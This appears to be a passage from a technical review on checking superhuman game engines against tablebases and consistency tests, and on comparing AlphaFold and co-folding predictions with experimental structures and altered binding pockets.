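*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela on 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.5% of winning positions and 1.7% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.3% and 1.1%. Mistakes were again more common when the correct outcome was rare. A queen nearly always beats a rook, and only about 5% of the queen-against-rook positions in the test were draws. Stockfish made mistakes in 9.6% of those draws and 1% of the wins, and Leela in 4.6% and 0.8%.

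Sadmine and colleagues also looked at winning positions in which the weaker side had only a king and a pawn. Human players rarely miss the chance to capture that last pawn. In most of these endgames, both engines made fewer mistakes when the pawn was under attack. With a queen and a rook, however, Stockfish made more mistakes when the pawn was under attack. It made 2,388 mistakes in about 932,000 of these queen-and-rook positions. The pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions it got wrong, compared with 58% of those it got right.

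These figures are a poor guide to how well Stockfish plays in normal use. Its network is small and fast because the engine relies on searching a huge number of positions. Sadmine and colleagues repeated four of the tests with both engines searching up to 400 positions, and Leela still did better. But *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that Stockfish 15.1 had to search about 81,000 positions to play as well as Leela did with 400. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below Stockfish's full strength. Haque notes that Stockfish is designed to pick weaker moves sometimes at its lower skill settings, so some of the mistakes may come from the rating limit.

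Both engines can also look up these endgames in tablebases during a game instead of working them out. The mistakes matter mainly as a sample of how the engines might go wrong in positions that no tablebase covers.

### Go endgames and awari

Go has no tablebases for the full-sized board, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But late in the game, the areas still in dispute are often separated by stones that neither side can capture, so a solver can work out each area exactly and combine the results.

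Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo's moves in *Analysing KataGo*. Their hardest test was a set of 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, in which White moves first and can win by half a point. KataGo found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. It did better on 126 positions from perfectly played continuations of some of the problems, finding a winning move in 94% without search and in 98% with 100 visits.

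As Husna and Müller increased the search in steps to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then began to fall. One problem has a single winning move, and KataGo did not choose it even with more than 200,000 visits. Its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% throughout, although the position is a certain win with perfect play. When KataGo played the solver from winning positions with 500 visits, it won 90.8% of the time.

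KataGo often chose a winning move that was not the most valuable one available. In one set of 345 positions, its network always chose a winning move but chose the most valuable one only 73% of the time. That is good enough when KataGo has a comfortable lead, but in a game decided by half a point, giving up even a little value can lose it.

These problems show that KataGo is some way from perfect play, but most are not evidence of the kind of blunder that the cyclic attack exploits. They come from a mathematics book, and an ordinary player would probably fail many of them too. Husna and Müller did find some mistakes in simple endgames, particularly those with several long corridors of similar value, where KataGo often chose a slightly less valuable capture.

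Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari Is Solved*, computed the exact result of all 889 billion positions in awari, an African board game played with 48 stones. They then checked eight games between Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion level. Experts had expected both to play almost perfectly, but Marvin had chosen a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%.

Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it gave up even one stone, whether or not it changed the result, so these rates can't be compared directly with the chess figures. By that standard, Marvin made 13 wrong moves in the deciding game and still won. Each program gave up about a quarter of a stone per move on average. Some errors came as early as the third move, in openings the programs' developers had prepared.

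Where no exact answers exist, a tester might use a stronger program as the reference. This fails if both programs misjudge the same kind of position, as several Go programs do with ring-shaped groups.

### Checking a program's answers against each other

Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in Leela's evaluations. Suppose that two positions must have the same true value *v*, and that the program rates them *a* and *b*. Then

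$$|a-v|+|b-v|\ \ge\ |a-b|$$

so at least one of the ratings is wrong by at least half the gap between them. The tester doesn't need to know *v*, or which of the two ratings is worse.

They tested four rules:

- **Mirroring.** If White and Black swap setups and the other side is to move, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- **Board symmetries.** Pawns move in only one direction, but the other pieces move alike in all directions. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling therefore changes nothing.
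- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value of the position.
- **Recommended moves.** The value of a position is the value after the best move, so it should stay almost the same when the engine's own choice is played.

For three of the rules, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. The board symmetries required positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 at random, giving each side a king and the same three other pieces. Leela used 400 visits. Its evaluation is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so it runs from −1 to 1. If the chance of a draw is unchanged, a gap of 0.5 means the chance of winning differs by 25 percentage points.

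| Rule | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.07% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

The 0.03% for recommended moves is about 120 of the 400,000 real positions. The symmetry figures look worse partly because each is the largest gap across seven altered versions of a board, while the other rules compare only two positions.

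One of the inconsistent pairs comes from a master-level game. Leela, playing Black, recommended moving a rook to the square e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the rook move, a new search put Black's chance at 0%. If the rook move was best, the two estimates should have been nearly equal. The first was badly wrong, because the move lets White force checkmate. Leela would have made this blunder in a real game at the same settings.

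Increasing Leela's search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, made it more consistent but cut the number of recommended-move failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap.

Fluri and colleagues also ran a directed search for boards that Leela evaluated inconsistently. Their program started with 1,000 random boards without pawns and kept those whose evaluations changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then combined and slightly changed these boards to produce the next set, and repeated the process. With Leela at 1,600 visits, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.5 for 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards, compared with 0.05% in a random search of the same size.

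Stockfish 15.1 also broke all four rules. It had gaps above 0.5 more often than Leela, but it reports a certain win or loss much more readily, which makes its gaps larger. A version with an older, hand-written evaluation was more consistent than the neural version when it searched about 50 times as many positions to reach the same strength. When both searched the same number of positions, the hand-written version was about as inconsistent or worse.

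Shallow search seems to explain many of Stockfish's failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which Méndez and others tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions, with a search only ten moves deep, counting both sides. They found violations of every rule they tested. When Martin and others repeated the work with deeper searches, Stockfish was much more consistent. For each position, they found a depth beyond which the differences disappeared.

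A program can pass all of these checks with wrong evaluations, for example by rating every position as a draw. KataGo could likewise misjudge a doomed ring of stones in the same way however the board was rotated. The recommended-move rule is more likely to catch that error, because KataGo's estimate drops sharply when it finally detects the threat to its ring. But the test set would need to include such positions, which almost never occur in ordinary games.

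### Go positions with meaningless stones added

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, applied a similar idea to Go. They added one or two stones that should make no difference to a position and checked whether the program being tested still played a good move. Each stone had to be in territory that already belonged to one side and worth no more than a pass. They used a Go program with 800 visits to judge whether the altered position was still equivalent to the original, and gave it the best move from the original position as a hint because the added stones might have fooled it too.

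In one example, KataGo with 50 visits correctly chose a move that captures a large group of white stones. After Lan and colleagues added two stones in irrelevant places, it instead saved four of its own stones and let the white group live, a mistake that an amateur could see.

By adding two stones, the attack could make KataGo with 50 visits play a losing move in 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero self-play games. Against networks playing without search, it worked more than 90% of the time. Amateur players checked some of the examples and agreed that the program's move was obviously inferior in 90% of them.

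The 58% is the share of games in which the attack, after searching through many possible placements of two stones, found at least one that made KataGo blunder. It doesn't measure how often KataGo blunders when two stones are added at random. KataGo also used little search in these tests. Lan and colleagues regard 50 visits as enough for superhuman play, but Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo network they attacked needed around 128 to surpass the best humans.

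A further objection is that the altered games are unrealistic. A real opponent can't choose KataGo's moves for it, and strong players almost never make two pointless moves in a row. Lan and colleagues put the extra stones at the end of the game record, so each player appears to have just wasted a move. Programs of this kind take recent moves or positions as part of their input, so the network may be reacting to these unusual recent moves more than misreading the board. Putting the same stones earlier in the record would help separate the two explanations. The blunders are still real errors, since a beginner shown the altered board would not be confused by the extra stones.

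### Fortresses and other positions that engines misjudge

A fortress is a chess position in which the weaker side can hold a draw despite having much less material, because the stronger side cannot break through. For example, suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a lone king. If the black king reaches the corner where the pawn would promote, and the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, White can never drive the king out and the game is a draw.

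Tablebases settle that example, but many fortresses have more than seven pieces. An engine that judges them by patterns from ordinary games may report a large advantage, since extra material usually wins. Searching further often doesn't help, because every line leads to another position with the same extra material, and the search may stop before reaching the draw. A human can sometimes see at once that neither side can make progress.

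Current engines handle many standard fortresses well but can still misjudge unusual ones. There appears to be no published count of how often recent versions, such as the Stockfish 18 used in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), misjudge them. The Stockfish results above come from version 15.1, and Hu and colleagues note that Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1.

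*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* used another consistency check, accepting a position as equal only if Stockfish's score stayed stable as the search went deeper. This removes positions whose scores keep changing, but a misjudged fortress can have the same wrong score at every depth.

Sacrifices cause a different kind of error, and search is better at correcting it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines chess puzzles that Leela's network solves in its second-to-last layer but gets wrong in its final output. The winning move in these puzzles is often a sacrifice, which goes against the cautious play that works in most games. With enough search, the full engine still found the right moves.

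### Whether chess has anything like the cyclic attack

Nobody appears to have found a plan that lets a weak player repeatedly beat a full-strength chess engine, or to have published an attacker trained in 2025 or 2026 that beats Stockfish or Leela. The closest work on these engines is Fluri and colleagues' search for boards that the engines evaluate inconsistently. The search finds evaluation errors, but it doesn't have to reach those boards by playing from the start of a game. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own chess program, but the attacker beat only an early version of the program.

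Chess engines may be harder to exploit than KataGo. The cyclic attack develops over more than 100 moves, whereas many of the worst chess errors in these studies are tactical and disappear with more search. Stockfish also searches far more positions than KataGo, so it depends less on its network's evaluation of any one of them. These reasons are plausible but untested, since no published attack on a chess engine seems to have used nearly as much computation as Wang and colleagues spent on KataGo, and their cyclic adversary made little progress for much of its training.

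The tablebase results can't settle the question, because they cover only positions with at most five pieces, and a game starts with 32. Even the largest complete tablebases stop at seven, and Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that work on eight-piece positions was still under way. Leela's low error rates in these endgames are weak evidence of how well it plays in a crowded middle game, where a long-term misjudgement has more time to do damage.

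An attacker also has a harder task in chess because draws are possible. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player who draws by steering an engine into a fortress has not exploited it in the game-theoretic sense, since the engine still gets the full value of the game. To show that a chess engine is exploitable from the normal starting position, an attacker would have to beat it.

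## Predicted protein structures compared with experiment

A structure measured in the laboratory is the closest thing to a chess tablebase for a protein. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and compute an electron density map, which shows roughly where the atoms are. They then fit an atomic model to the map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. Unlike a tablebase entry, a deposited structure can contain mistakes, and it shows the protein only under the conditions of the experiment. Structure predictors are also trained on the PDB, so a fair test needs structures that were not in the training data.

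### Blind tests at CASP

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories about to publish a protein's structure send its sequence to the organisers, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. Before CASP, developers mostly tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this risks biasing predictions towards the known answers, even when developers are careful.

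AlphaFold's reputation comes largely from CASP14 in 2020. AlphaFold 2 predicted 70 of the nearly 100 proteins there as accurately as experimental methods, according to the technology news site The Decoder. CASP assessors once had to ask whether the methods were useful at all, but now they mostly ask how close the field is to not needing experiments, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

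*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictions of single proteins at CASP16, in 2024, had the right overall fold in every case. This result counts only the best model submitted by any group for each protein or part of a protein. Someone who uses a single predictor can't choose among different groups' models, and most groups were poor at identifying their own best models.

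One difficult target was a fragment of a virus protein. Most groups predicted that the end of the fragment would stick out as a long helix, but in the experimental structure it folds back and joins a sheet. Yuan and colleagues suspect that cutting the protein changed its shape, and that current methods are insensitive to such cuts. Complexes of several proteins were much harder. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

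According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026), the CASP16 results suggested a "performance plateau", so the organisers aimed CASP17 at known weak areas, including antibodies bound to their targets, drug-like molecules, RNA, and proteins with few known relatives. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their outputs. The rankings show that EnsembleFold did better than its competitors in those categories, but they don't measure how closely its predictions matched experiment.

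AlphaFold 3 earned a similar reputation for predicting where a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, binds to a protein. On the PoseBusters benchmark, it placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their measured position, compared with 38% for DiffDock, the best earlier program. Given the location of the binding site, AlphaFold 3 reached over 93% and AutoDock Vina, a physics-based program, about 60%. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) quote these figures in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics...* and consider this close to experimental accuracy, because small molecules move around in their binding sites.

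### AlphaFold predictions and crystal data

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions for 102 proteins directly with electron density maps. They computed the maps without the deposited structures, so mistakes in those structures could not count against AlphaFold. They did use AlphaFold predictions to make the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

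AlphaFold's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited structures, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some predictions were excellent, and one differed from the deposited structure by only 0.5 Å RMSD. In another protein, six consecutive amino acids fit the map poorly even though AlphaFold had given them very high confidence.

A protein's shape can also vary a little from one crystal to another, so Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. The table gives the error in the position of each amino acid's central carbon atom, sorted by AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT.

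| Comparison | Median difference | Differences above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Prediction, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even the most confident predictions were wrong by more than 2 Å for one amino acid in ten. Most errors are small but a few are huge, so the median error is a poor guide to how wrong the worst part of a structure is.

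Some of the large errors are in how whole sections of a protein are positioned relative to each other. When Terwilliger and colleagues smoothly bent each prediction towards the deposited structure, the median RMSD fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, the same as for pairs of crystals treated this way. Since pLDDT estimates distances to neighbouring atoms, it can correctly give a high score to a section that is in the wrong place.

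AlphaFold also makes errors in side chains, the parts that differ from one kind of amino acid to another and often touch a drug. Bending does not explain these errors. To test the side chains separately, the team attached each predicted one to the measured backbone. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains differed substantially from the deposited structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the map. For pairs of crystals, the figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that researchers had singled out in their papers, where 53 of 733 side chains (7%) contradicted the map.

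A 7% error rate matters more when a whole binding site must be right. If errors were independent, a site with 15 amino acids would have a 66% chance of containing at least one side chain that contradicts the data. At the 2% rate for pairs of crystals, the chance would be 26%. Real errors probably cluster, so more sites would have no errors but others would have several.

### Proteins with two folds

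Fold-switching proteins change between two stable structures, often when they bind another molecule. They may make up 4–5% of all proteins, according to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026).

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 fold-switching proteins in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*. Both structures of every protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, and most were probably in AlphaFold 3's. AlphaFold 3 predicted both folds for 7 of the 92 proteins, even when the team supplied binding partners. The best single method, AF-cluster, predicted both for 18. It gives AlphaFold 2 different groups of related sequences in the hope that some will favour the second fold. All the methods together produced more than 280,000 structures and predicted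 both folds for 32 proteins, or 35%.

The team then tested seven proteins whose second structure was not in the training data. Five of the seven are distant relatives of RfaH, a bacterial protein whose two folds were probably in the training data. About 280,000 more predictions produced a success for one of the seven, the relative whose switching section was most like RfaH's. By itself, the difference between 35% and one in seven is weak evidence of memorisation, because a true success rate of 35% would still give a 23% chance of at most one success in seven. The five relatives are also not really independent tests.

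Stronger evidence comes from how AlphaFold reaches its predictions. Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together during evolution, so comparing related sequences can reveal which ones are close. AlphaFold 2 normally uses this information and refines its first prediction in repeated passes. Chakravarty and colleagues gave it only the sequence of the section of the protein RfaH that switches between two folds, and allowed a single pass. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, as in a known structure of the whole protein, but in experiments the isolated section folds into a sheet. The network had apparently linked the sequence to a structure from its training data.

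Closely related sequences can cause the same kind of error. The human protein BCCIPα shares 80% of its sequence with BCCIPβ but has a completely different measured structure. More than half of the AF-cluster predictions for BCCIPα had the structure of BCCIPβ, and none matched its own measured structure. The experiment examined BCCIPα bound to another protein, so BCCIPα might have the predicted shape when alone. But including that protein in the input didn't correct the prediction.

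Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, dispute the memorisation account. They argue that AlphaFold 2 finds second folds by detecting evolutionary links in small groups of related sequences. When they shuffled the data to destroy those links, the model found the right structures less often. Lee and Porter, whose group also ran the 92-protein study, replied by testing CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers had retrained without the second structures. They gave it the 12 groups of sequences that Wayment-Steele and colleagues had highlighted, and none of its 1,200 predictions matched experiment. This suggests that AlphaFold 2 needed the second structures in its training data, even if evolutionary links also helped.

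AlphaFold can predict structures it did not train on. In a broader test, CFold correctly predicted 57% of proteins' alternative structures, mostly those involving small or moderate movements. *AlphaFold two years on* describes crystallographers who used AlphaFold predictions to interpret X-ray data after every starting model from the PDB had failed. One of the proteins solved with AlphaFold's help had a new fold. Interpreting X-ray data this way requires a starting model that closely resembles the real protein, so these successes are good evidence that the predictions were right.

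### Familiar and unfamiliar ligands

Evolutionary data helps much less with drugs, since most drug-like molecules have no family of related sequences to compare. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether co-folding models can place ligands in ways that don't resemble their training examples. Its benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 high-quality crystal structures released after 30 September 2021, the training-data cutoff for the four models compared.

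Each complex received a score for its similarity to the closest training example. The score multiplies the ligands' overlap in shape and chemical features by the fraction of the binding pocket that matches. For example, an 80% overlap in a pocket that half matches would score 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's RMSD was below 2 Å and the distances between ligand and protein atoms were also accurate.

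All four models did much worse as similarity fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports low scores in newer tests on the low-similarity part of Runs N' Poses. The table below compares these with scores on FoldBench, a more general benchmark, so some of the gap may come from other differences between the two test sets.

| Model | FoldBench ligands | Low-similarity Runs N' Poses |
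|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |

Judging from the percentages, the low-similarity set probably has only about 90 cases. That is too few to rank the three models reliably, but enough to show that they all have trouble with unfamiliar ligands.

Most benchmarks contain few such cases. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters score above 50 for similarity to the training data. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar complexes in a test, the average success rate is

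$$A=(1-u)\,A_{\text{familiar}}+u\,A_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

If AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 89% of familiar complexes and 29% of unfamiliar ones, it would average 81% on a test with 13% unfamiliar complexes, as in PoseBusters. That matches its published score. If half the complexes were unfamiliar, the average would be 59%, and a chemist who works only on unfamiliar complexes would see a success rate of 29%. These figures are illustrative, because the 29% comes from a different test with a stricter definition of success, but they show how a system can average 81% and still fail on most unfamiliar cases.

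To test whether unfamiliar complexes are simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues gave a physics-based docking program the correct shape of each protein and the location of its pocket, then took the best of 25 attempts. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar ligands are not unusually hard to place once the protein's shape is known. The co-folding models usually found the right pocket, and their main difficulty was placing an unfamiliar ligand within it.

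More training data has not yet solved the problem of predicting complexes unlike those in the training set. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1, so more of the test cases resembled its training data, but it did not clearly improve on the others. On familiar cases, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, although choosing that complex required knowing the correct structure.

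Other tests have had more favourable results. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes and three virtual screens*, three co-folding models placed 90% to 92% of ligands in the right area of the protein Mac1, compared with 80% for a docking program. The study concludes that co-folding can accurately reproduce the positions of ligands unlike those in the training data. But the 90% to 92% figures include any ligand whose centre is within 2.5 Å of its experimental position, even if it points the wrong way. All the complexes also involve the same protein, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy on new binding pockets.

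### When confidence scores warn the user

In ordinary proteins, pLDDT is a fairly good guide to the size of the errors, which rise steadily as the score falls. DeepMind found that pLDDT had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy it estimates and was not too high or too low overall. Low scores also often mark disordered regions, where the predicted coordinates should not be taken literally because the protein has no fixed shape.

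High scores need more care, partly because they are common. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86% of amino acids scored above 90. Weighting each band's error rate by its share of amino acids gives an overall rate of about 13% for errors above 2 Å. About two-thirds of those errors were in amino acids with scores above 90, so a user who checked only the low-scoring regions would miss most of them.

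A score is calibrated, meaning right on average, over an input distribution *D* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\text{accuracy}(x)\mid\text{score}(x)=c]=c$$

for every score *c*. This allows the score to be too high for a rare group as long as it is slightly too low for the others. Fold-switching proteins seem to be such a group. About 30% of all AF-cluster structures matched neither known fold, but among its highest-ranked structures the figure was nearly 70%. AF-cluster had found the less common fold for 18 proteins, but only seven of these remained when Chakravarty and colleagues kept just the high-confidence predictions. AlphaFold's scores were selecting against correct answers.

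AlphaFold 3 reports a separate score, ipTM, for how well the parts of a complex fit together. *Benchmarking AlphaFold3's protein-protein complex accuracy* (Wee and Wei, 2024) examined 317 protein complexes. Of the 40 with the largest RMSD, only six were among the 40 with the lowest ipTM, and about five would be expected by chance. RMSD is a somewhat imperfect test of ipTM, because ipTM rates the contact between proteins, while a flexible region far from the contact can raise the RMSD. Still, the result shows that a high ipTM does not guarantee that the whole complex is accurate.

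Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the confidence score ipTM could separate correct ligand predictions from incorrect ones. The best cut-off was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a prediction scoring 0.9 would be classed as correct for Chai-1 but incorrect for the other two. On test sets with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the score classified 70% to 90% of predictions correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the other models.

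That accuracy did not depend much on similarity to the training data, but the chance that a high-scoring prediction is good still does. Suppose that a score correctly classifies 75% of good predictions and 75% of bad ones. If 89% of predictions are good, as assumed above for familiar complexes, a prediction that passes the cut-off has a 96% chance of being good. If only 29% are good, the chance is 55%. A user who learned to trust high scores on familiar complexes would be badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

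Generating more predictions doesn't help much if the model can't identify the best one. When co-folding models made 25 predictions per complex, their top-ranked prediction was usually not much better than one picked at random. In tests that also included deliberately mutated sequences, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) found that the structure with the highest AlphaFold 3 confidence was the most accurate no more than 35% of the time.

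### Which proteins have measured structures

All these comparisons require an experimental structure, which researchers can't obtain for every protein. Some proteins don't form crystals, and flexible parts often don't show up clearly in the data. Of the 103 structures that laboratories offered to CASP16, 50 came from X-ray crystallography, 49 from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and only four from nuclear magnetic resonance, which can follow molecules as they move in solution (*Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*).

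People use predictions far more widely. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* contains more than 260 million predicted structures. OpenFold, which has the same design as AlphaFold 2, was trained on about 130,000 different protein chains, or about one for every 2,000 predictions in the database.

The proteins in a test can be much easier to predict than those people use AlphaFold for. In the full set of human proteins, only 36% of amino acids have a pLDDT above 90, compared with 86% in Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, and 42% score below 70, compared with 2%. If the error rate in each pLDDT band were the same for human proteins, the share of amino acids misplaced by more than 2 Å would rise from 13% to a little over 40%. Much of that increase would come from disordered regions, which have no single correct position, so the 40% can't be treated as AlphaFold's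 error rate on human proteins. But the 13% clearly doesn't apply to human proteins in general either. The sample seems easy even by the standards of the PDB, since its median RMSD was 1.0 Å, compared with the 2.3 Å DeepMind had found in a larger set of recent structures.

Crystallography tends to capture a protein's most common shape, as Lee and Porter point out, so a prediction can match the PDB and still miss a rarer shape that the protein needs to do its job. A prediction can also disagree with an experiment and still show a shape the protein really takes. For the only CASP16 single-protein target measured by magnetic resonance, many groups predicted a helix where the experiment showed a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues think the helix might be a real alternative shape, but nobody has yet tested this.

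Stricter quality checks make the answers in a benchmark more reliable but can narrow the sample further. Runs N' Poses includes only crystal structures in which every heavy atom of the ligand and its pocket is visible and has a single position. This excludes ligands that move around in the pocket, which a chemist may need to know about. New structures don't necessarily fill the gaps, because laboratories often study proteins and ligands similar to earlier ones. Three-quarters of the ligands in Runs N' Poses scored above 50 for similarity to the training data, even though all the structures were released after training ended.

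## Predicted structures when the sequence or binding site is altered

Researchers can also test a structure predictor without a measured structure to compare against. They alter a protein or ligand in a way whose effect should be clear from chemistry, then check whether the prediction changes accordingly. For example, if positive charges hold a negatively charged molecule in a pocket, removing them should weaken the binding. This is similar to the consistency checks on chess engines, except that the two answers should usually differ instead of matching.

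### ATP in an altered pocket

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups, and positively charged amino acids in CDK2's binding pocket hold this tail in place.

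Masters and colleagues chose the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of ATP and replaced all of them, in three different ways:

- **Glycine** has almost no side chain, so it removes the pocket's grip on ATP but leaves the space open.
- **Phenylalanine** is bulky and repels water, so 11 copies should fill the pocket and push ATP out.
- **Dissimilar amino acids** replace small with large and water-repelling with polar, or the reverse. The team chose them by the Miyata distance,

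which combines the gaps in polarity *p* and volume *v* between amino acids *a* and *b*:

$$\text{distance}(a,b)^2=\frac{(p_a-p_b)^2}{\sigma_p^2}+\frac{(v_a-v_b)^2}{\sigma_v^2}$$

Dividing by the standard deviations σ of the two kinds of gap puts them on a common scale.

With the natural sequence, all four models placed ATP correctly, with RMSDs from 0.2 Å for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 Å for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. They predicted nearly the same pose when the binding-site residues were changed to glycine. With phenylalanine, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom left ATP entirely inside the pocket, while the other two shifted it but kept it close. With dissimilar amino acids, the models again placed ATP in the original pocket. Several predictions for the altered pockets contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

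Nobody measured these altered proteins in a laboratory. As a check, Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations that move the ligand in and out of the pocket many times and estimate how often it would be bound.

| CDK2 pocket | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 61% | In the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | In the pocket, in much the same pose |
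| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two inside the pocket, two shifted but close |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | In the pocket |

The glycine result is therefore weak evidence of a failure. ATP can still touch the protein's backbone and nothing blocks it from entering the binding site, so the old pose is a reasonable prediction. The other two predictions are much harder to defend.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. The team therefore repeated the tests on MEK1, another enzyme, with an inhibitor that none of the models had trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 kept the inhibitor in nearly the same pose after all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had already failed on the natural protein. Masters and colleagues suggest that the inputs are partly responsible. Most of these models also use related sequences and similar known structures. After a few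 amino acids change, a database search will probably return the same ones, and much of the input will still describe the original protein.

### The same test on 285 complexes

Masters and colleagues then tested only AlphaFold 3, making the same three changes to the 285 complexes of CASF-2016, a standard test set. Before any change, AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 Å of its measured position in 78% of complexes with a confidence score above 80. After the changes, it still did so in 42% to 52%, depending on the type of change. If these are largely the same complexes, about 54% to 67% of the correct placements remained after the binding site was destroyed.

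AlphaFold 3 therefore did move the ligand in a sizeable minority of cases, but it is difficult for a user to know which. The share of unchanged poses hardly depended on the confidence score, and the team found no protein family or chemical property that separated the cases where the ligand moved from those where it didn't. The number of similar training examples did not predict whether the ligand moved either.

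A co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere because it can't indicate that the ligand doesn't bind. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (Lu and Huang, 2026) points out that the model's confidence score is implicitly conditional on the interaction being real. A high score for a disrupted binding pocket might therefore mean only that this is the likeliest place for the ligand if it binds at all. This is a fair defence of some of the scores, but it doesn't excuse overlapping atoms or help chemists who use the scores to decide whether a molecule binds.

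Overlapping atoms are the easier problem to fix. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 produced no physically valid structure in five attempts for 26% of a set of CASP15 targets. The paper's method makes small corrections during the last steps of a prediction, pushing clashing atoms apart and repairing distorted ligands. It made every final structure valid on five benchmarks for two other models, Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, without reducing accuracy. But the method checks only geometry, not whether the ligand belongs in the pocket. In the phenylalanine test, it might leave ATP in the wrong place and remove the overlaps a chemist could have used to spot the error.

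### Altered ligands

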